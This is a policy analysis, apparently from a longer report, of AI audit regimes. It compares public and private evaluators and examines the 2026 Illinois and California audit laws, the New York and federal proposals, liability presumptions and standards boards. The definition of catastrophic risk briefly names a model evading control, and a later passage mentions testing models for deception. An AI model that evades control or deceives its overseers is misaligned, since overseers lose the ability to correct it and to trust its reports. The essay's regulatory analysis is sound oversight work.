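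The Commerce Secretary also made the centre the industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government", and its new name puts advancing innovation before standards. Regular contact with companies probably helps the centre get access to their models, but it also means that companies turn for help to the same officials who might have to report a dangerous model. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, but it gives the public less reason for confidence than one from somebody the centre doesn't test.

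### Dividing the work

A government can do part of an evaluation itself and leave the rest to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into three steps that different organisations can carry out: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. The paper looks at who does each step in nine existing systems, such as aircraft certification and company accounts.

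Stein and colleagues would first ask how *critical* the audit is. An audit is more critical if the risks are poorly understood, if a failure could badly hurt people outside the company, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the evidence is sensitive. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. For less critical audits, efficiency matters more, so the choice depends on who has the staff, skills and access to do the work at the necessary scale. Private auditors have the advantage when there are many products to check. Stein and colleagues would let the company choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

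They also scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on criticality and related factors. Accounting averaged 1.43, aviation 2.43 and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants 2.66. Advanced AI could be anywhere from 1.7, not far above accounting, to 2.86, above nuclear plants. That range is too wide to settle how much governments should do. The scores also rest on rough substitutes, such as the number of news articles for public concern and the length of technical standards for how well people understand a risk.

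Stein and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation. They describe who audits what in existing industries but don't measure whether those audits work. Aviation is their example of heavy public involvement at every step, yet Boeing did most of the risk assessment for the 737 MAX software, so a chart of official responsibilities can make a regulator look more involved than it is.

The framework is still useful for thinking about particular audits. Stein and colleagues leave out audits of finished products, but their questions also apply to the job-screening program. Its hiring records are private but not state secrets, and the calculation requires few resources once the auditor has them. A biased program can do real harm to the people it rejects, though not on the scale of a nuclear accident. There are also far too many such programs for one government office to examine. These considerations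 all favour private auditors. However, nobody has settled which measure to use, so a public body should choose it and, until the test is standard, choose the auditor as well.

The case for a public evaluator is stronger when the test is whether a frontier model can help an untrained person make a nerve agent, because the evidence is itself dangerous, the possible harm is enormous and the methods are new. Only a handful of companies build such models, so a public body could examine each of them. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior company staff, and estimate that a single threat could need up to a dozen auditors.

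| Step | Bias audit of the job-screening program | Test for help with a nerve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the test | A public body fixes the measure after hearing from vendors, auditors and applicants | A public body, with outside experts who have security clearance |
| Collecting the evidence | A private auditor that the public body appoints | The public body, using a model without safeguards that the company supplies |
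| Judging the evidence | The private auditor, with the public body repeating a sample | The public body |

A weakness of the right-hand column is that one institution controls all three steps. Executive Order 14409, which covers hacking ability rather than chemical weapons, has the same weakness because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody with the relevant expertise can catch errors. It proposes bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. These centres would be independent of the companies but would still depend on the Defense Department for contracts.

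Public evaluation on this scale would need many more people. Stein and colleagues scaled the number of staff who do this work in other industries to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion a year. AI would need 100 to 200 public auditors if it were staffed like medical devices, 600 to 900 if it were staffed like aviation, and fewer than 30 if it were staffed like accounting, where private firms do most of the work. Stein and colleagues call these figures first approximations, and the industry has grown a great deal since 2024.

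### When is a regulator more objective?

A regulator is probably more objective than a commissioned auditor when the government has no particular stake in the result. A minister is unlikely to care whether one company's job-screening program passes its bias audit, while an auditor hired by the vendor has an obvious reason to care. The regulator is more likely to lack time or skill than objectivity, and more funding can fix those shortages. It also needs a legal right to the evidence, because without one it depends on the vendor's goodwill, as private evaluators do.

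A public body's advantage shrinks or disappears when the government wants a certain answer, perhaps because it is buying the system, approved it earlier or sees the vendor as important to the country's lead in AI, whereas a commissioned auditor has only the vendor to please. Auditors can also be freer to speak. In November 2026, METR published its main conclusions about Anthropic's research despite heavy redactions, while the American government's testers were publishing nothing.

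Frontier AI is a difficult case for public evaluation. Secrecy and the scale of the danger are the best reasons to have a government run the nerve-agent test, but they also keep outsiders from checking it, and the government has more at stake in frontier AI companies than in a vendor of hiring software. Fixed terms for the testers' leaders and a duty to publish at least the conclusion of each test would help. Because a government can silence its own testers more easily than another country's, it would also help to have a second country's institute repeat the most important tests.

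## Do the new audit laws copy the safeguards of financial auditing?

The 2026 AI audit laws in Illinois and California copy some of the safeguards of financial auditing, but neither state created a board to write audit standards or a body to inspect auditors' work regularly. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire a private auditor every year. California has set rules for AI auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one.

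### Whom the Illinois law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The vendor of the job-screening program meets neither condition, so Illinois won't require it to hire an auditor.

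The Act covers only *catastrophic risk*, so the audit does not cover bias or ethics. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

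The bill met little resistance in Illinois. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state's Senate and 110 to 0 in its House. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of California's own bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July.

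Each covered company must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its own account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must address ten topics, such as the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The auditor checks whether the company complied with its framework and the related reporting rules.

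The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired a few former AI researchers on contract could probably meet this test. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

### One company's first audit year

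Suppose a developer with revenue of $2 billion in 2027 releases new models in March, June and October 2028. The table sets out its main duties.

| When | What the company must do | Does the auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2027, renewed yearly | File a statement naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs | No |
| 1 January 2028 | Publish its framework and follow it | Yes |
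| By each of the three releases | Publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments | Yes |
| Normally every three months | Send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | Yes |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident | Report it to the agency and the attorney general | Not directly |
| Within 30 days of receiving the audit report | Publish a summary and a redacted copy | In the next audit |

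The two "no" answers arise because the auditor examines compliance only with "this Section", which contains the framework and reporting rules but not the duties to report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally, which is broader than the text. A company that concealed an incident could therefore get a good audit report, unless it had also broken a promise in its framework about handling incidents.

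Now suppose the framework promises that a safety committee will approve each model before staff use it extensively, and the auditor finds that engineers began using the October model two weeks before the committee approved it. The auditor must describe any "material deviations" from the requirements, the reasons for them and whether the company has "substantially complied", but the Act defines neither term. The auditor could count one late approval out of three, or 14 days in breach out of 366, which is about 4% of the year. A financial auditor sets a limit in dollars beforehand, but this auditor has to choose what to measure as well as the limit.

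The report must also assess the company's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods, name the staff who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. The company then has about a month after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company that hired its auditor in December 2028 might publish nothing until well into 2029.

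### Where the Illinois audit is weak

The company being audited writes most of the criteria. Its framework must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the Act sets no minimum level of safety. One developer might promise to withhold any model that helps novices make a pathogen, while another promises only to consider such results before release. The second developer would pass an audit much more easily. The Act adds to the incentive to promise little, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. AstraZeneca's ethics audit and Europe's platform audits have much the same problem.

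The conflict-of-interest rules leave out most of the safeguards that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added to financial auditing. The company chooses its auditor and can replace it the next year. The company doesn't need independent directors to do the hiring or a new lead auditor every five years. An audit firm could help write the framework and then audit compliance with it, unless a court decides that a consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

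Auditors get better access than most evaluators of frontier AI have had. They are entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. That would have helped METR's investigators at OpenAI, who depended on what the company agreed to supply. But the developer can make auditors read the material on its premises and stop them from copying it or taking notes. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they might leave an auditor with little evidence to show if someone later questioned the report.

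The company sends regulators a redacted copy of the report, and the redactions still apply if regulators ask for access. Permitted grounds for redaction include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and the company must describe the reason for each redaction as far as it safely can. The attorney general might get the full text in a lawsuit. The Act exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have them sometimes. But the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue before seeing the parts the company removed.

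A company that skips the audit, breaks the framework or makes a misleading statement about it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the company in the example, $1 million is 0.05% of revenue. The audit might cost at least as much, since AstraZeneca's auditors needed about 2,000 hours, which comes to $1 million at an assumed $500 an hour. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although other laws on fraud or negligence might apply.

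The audit will probably still be useful. The law firm Cooley warns clients that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and what its staff do. The public would want an audit to expose those gaps, but the risk of exposure also gives companies a reason to prefer auditors who write vaguely. Cooley advises companies to review how legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court, applies to the process.

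### California's rules for auditors

The Assembly committee's analysis lists several previous California bills whose early versions required audits, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. Legislators removed the requirement from SB 53 and from a law on companion chatbots before passing them. As of July 2026, no California law required an independent audit of an AI system.

In a letter quoted in the analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups gave as a reason that the AI auditing profession is "virtually non-existent" and has no common procedures or rules of conduct. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September address part of this complaint, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

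The first law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. An auditor has to list its certifications, the laws it audits under and the standards it applies, but doesn't have to pass an examination. The registry will therefore help customers identify auditors more than judge their competence.

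A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply with state law. Suppose California required the vendor of the job-screening program to have a procedure for investigating complaints of bias. An outsider who checked that procedure would have to register, but one who ran 10,000 applications through the program to compare men's and women's pass rates probably wouldn't. An earlier version of the companion law, SB 813, defined the audit by whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. Accountants are more familiar with the kind of audit the new definition covers, but most people want to know about the system itself.

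AB 1405 has stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the Illinois law. Auditors can't evaluate a system or process that they helped to design. They can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was a client employee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, and their staff can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months afterwards. The final version dropped that rule, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ended.

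The audit report must disclose its limitations, including material gaps in the evidence or access, which is close to what METR and Transluce negotiated for themselves. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. The report goes to the client, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on conflicts and reports by following their own profession's standards. If an accountant breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates.

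California's enforcement relies on complaints. The state's Government Operations Agency may investigate when somebody reports an auditor, and it can remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and its enforcement was weak. Complaints should work somewhat better in California because the law protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, and they are the people most likely to know about it.

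SB 813 adds a higher grade of auditor. By January 2028, the same agency must set criteria for designating *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An applicant describes the metrics and methods it plans to use, and the agency considers the applicant's staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it would assess. An IVO can accept payment from those companies at market rates, but not payment that depends on the result. It must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding.

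CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the July version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that went well beyond it. Legislators removed the commission before the bill was enacted. The agency now only has to consider existing standards when it sets its criteria, so IVOs may end up largely choosing their own standards.

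The law expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step toward building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. Until audits are required, developers need another incentive to pay for them, such as the strong one SB 813 once offered.

### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

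In its first version as an AI bill, SB 813 made certification an *affirmative defence* in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. A developer whose model had a certificate at the time of the injury could have used it to avoid liability even if the injured person's case was otherwise sound. Legislators then weakened this to a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, so the court would assume the developer was careful until the other side showed otherwise. The enacted law drops the presumption too and makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

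Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. To win a negligence case, the patient's family would normally have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care would make that harder. The family would have to rebut that presumption, probably with evidence from the developer's own files, while the developer could start by citing an expert's approval.

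The argument for this bargain is mainly about incentives. If a certificate cut a developer's expected legal costs by $50 million a year, the developer would pay $5 million for the audit without being forced to by the state. Money on that scale could pay for building the profession that the trade groups say doesn't exist. Developers would also know in advance what counts as careful, instead of learning it from a jury years later. An organisation that has spent months examining a model may well judge the precautions better than judges and jurors, who aren't experts in AI. Because the presumption was rebuttable, a family that proved the developer had ignored a known danger could still win.

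But the same money would put pressure on the auditor. An IVO that refused the certificate would lose a $5 million client, and the developer could look for a more lenient IVO. The fee model would then predict more false passes, unless the state punished lenient IVOs heavily or picked the auditor itself. And the patient's family would bear the loss from a mistake, though they didn't choose the IVO and may never have heard of it.

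A presumption would also give outside evaluators' certificates more weight in court than their tests justify. Courts can sensibly defer to a certificate if it establishes that the product is probably safe, but evaluators can't yet show that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards will stop determined attackers.

The enacted compromise therefore seems right for now. A jury can hear both that the developer had an audit and what the auditor didn't examine. If legislators revive the presumption, they could try to reward only good audits by limiting it to the version and risks that the auditor tested, cancelling it if the developer withheld evidence, and making a careless IVO pay part of the damages.

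Some proposals set easier conditions for legal protection. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer had met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. Publishing a protocol is much easier than persuading an outsider that the company follows it.

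### Bills and studies elsewhere

A bill in New York would fix several faults in the Illinois law. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on 29 July and referred to a committee, would require large frontier developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year. The verifier would report any breaches of the company's framework and any parts of the framework that were too vague to check. It would also judge whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the findings. The verifier, not the company, would publish the summary, and officials could inspect the unredacted report. At first, companies could choose any verifier without a financial stake, but from 2029 the verifier would need state accreditation. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill with the same title, dates from May.

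The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) direct a legislative commission to evaluate whether the state should set up a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). If the commission recommends one, the General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires it to also consider whether a state agency could license IVOs. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. The law imposes no duties on AI companies, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes.

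The federal act in that title is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to the California committee, a large frontier developer would have to retain a federally licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and judge whether the company's framework and precautions were adequate. A federal centre would license IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, review their findings and refer cases to the attorney general. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, supports the draft and claims to have developed the IVO idea a decade ago.

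Obernolte's later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, would require the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. An auditor who found a serious fault would therefore have a strong reason to put it in writing. The bill would also require an IVO to demonstrate independence from the whole AI industry, not just its client. Newsom was still calling on the federal government to pass national rules when he signed California's laws in September.

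The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, concerns tests of models more than audits of companies. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to test their riskiest models themselves and also to have them tested by qualified independent evaluators, whom the developers choose. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The second exception is realistic in a field with so few evaluators, but it also excuses a developer whose terms no good evaluator would accept.

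### How the laws score

American financial auditing has all seven safeguards in the table, although they don't always work. "Liability" here means consequences for the auditor, not the company being audited.

| Support | Illinois (law) | California (two laws) | New York A. 11636 (bill) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Yes, yearly | No | Yes, yearly | Yes, twice a year |
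| Separate standards | No: the company writes its framework and the auditor picks the methods | Partly: the agency considers existing standards, but IVOs propose their own methods | Partly: the regulator sets the report's minimum contents | Partly: a federal centre sets standards of practice |
| Licensing | No | Partly: registration, with optional IVO status | Yes, from 2029 | Yes |
| Conflict rules | Partly: no shareholdings or result-based fees | Largely: also no auditing of one's own work | Partly: like Illinois, but the regulator can add more | Yes, written by the centre |
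| Inspection | No | Partly: after a complaint | Partly: officials can read full reports | Partly: the centre reviews findings |
| Liability | None in the Act | Partly: removal from the registry | Partly: loss of accreditation | Partly: loss of licence |
| Publication | Largely: a summary and a redacted report | No | Partly: a summary | Partly: combined findings only |

Illinois requires audits and publication, while California has most of the rules for auditors. California's rules may not cover the Illinois audits, because its definition of a covered audit refers to compliance with state law, presumably its own. An auditor could therefore examine a San Francisco company under Illinois law without registering in California. But a company might order one audit for both states, since California's SB 53 also makes large developers follow a published framework. The auditor would then probably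 have to register in California.

None of the four has an equivalent of the PCAOB's inspections. Officials who read a finished report can tell whether it is complete and makes sense, but not whether the auditor did the work. None of the four pays auditors from a neutral fund, either. Anthropic, which would be one of the audited companies, suggested pooled funding in a June policy proposal, according to the California committee.

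### The objection about fragmented rules

Technology companies complain most often that every state will write a different audit law. TechNet told the California committee that SB 813 would add to a "growing patchwork", citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. It feared that developers would face several sets of best practices, some of them technically incompatible, with no gain in safety.

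The laws passed so far give limited support to this fear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows California's and New York's definitions and structure, and that a common state model is emerging. Levi and colleagues list mostly differences of degree. Illinois and New York require incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a company that meets the shorter deadline meets both. TechNet was also objecting to a version of SB 813 that defined exceeding minimum compliance, and the legislature has since removed that definition.

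Differences between states' audit rules could cause more serious problems than differences between their deadlines. If New York passes its bill, a developer might need one report on whether it "substantially complied" and another on whether its redactions were lawful, from auditors working to different rules. The second audit would take money and staff time and might find little that the first had missed. California's agency has to let companies reuse similar audits where practicable. Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law instead of its own, but only if that law requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. Neither provision requires the states to agree on what a good audit is.

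A single federal law would solve the problem more completely. According to ML Strategies, the Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That would be a reasonable exchange if the federal audits were running before the suspension began. If Congress suspended the state laws first and IVOs were licensed late, as the EU's standards were late, developers might spend most of the three years without any required audit.

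### An audit standards board

David Manheim and colleagues made a broader version of the fragmentation argument in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024). They think publishing more audit standards can do harm, because the standards will be inconsistent, companies will ignore many of them, and AI will change faster than anyone revises them. They propose a permanent board that would develop and update audit methods, much as standing bodies do in accounting and in safety-critical industries such as aviation. Its standards would cover how a company develops AI as well as the finished system.

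SB 813's abandoned commission would have been a small version of such a board. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported it for much the same reason as Manheim and colleagues, arguing that technical rules in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which can call on thousands of specialists.

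The Chamber's objection to a commission for all of AI has some merit, but a board for frontier developers would have a much narrower subject and could appoint specialist panels. Established standards organisations can also be slow, and CEN and CENELEC are well behind schedule with the EU AI Act's standards. The trade groups' two positions are hard to reconcile. They oppose relying on auditors because there are no standards, but the Chamber also opposed the commission that would have written some, unless legislators changed the proposal.

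A harder problem for any board is that the science of evaluation may not be ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. If a board settled on a test too early, every auditor could repeat the same mistake. An advantage of California's looser approach is that competing IVOs with different methods might discover better ones.

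But much of what Illinois auditors need doesn't depend on new science, such as a way to test a model for deception. A board could decide when a late safety approval is a material deviation, how many internal records an auditor should sample, what evidence the auditor must keep and when the auditor should refuse to give an opinion. Illinois companies can begin hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, and as things stand each auditor will have to answer those questions alone.
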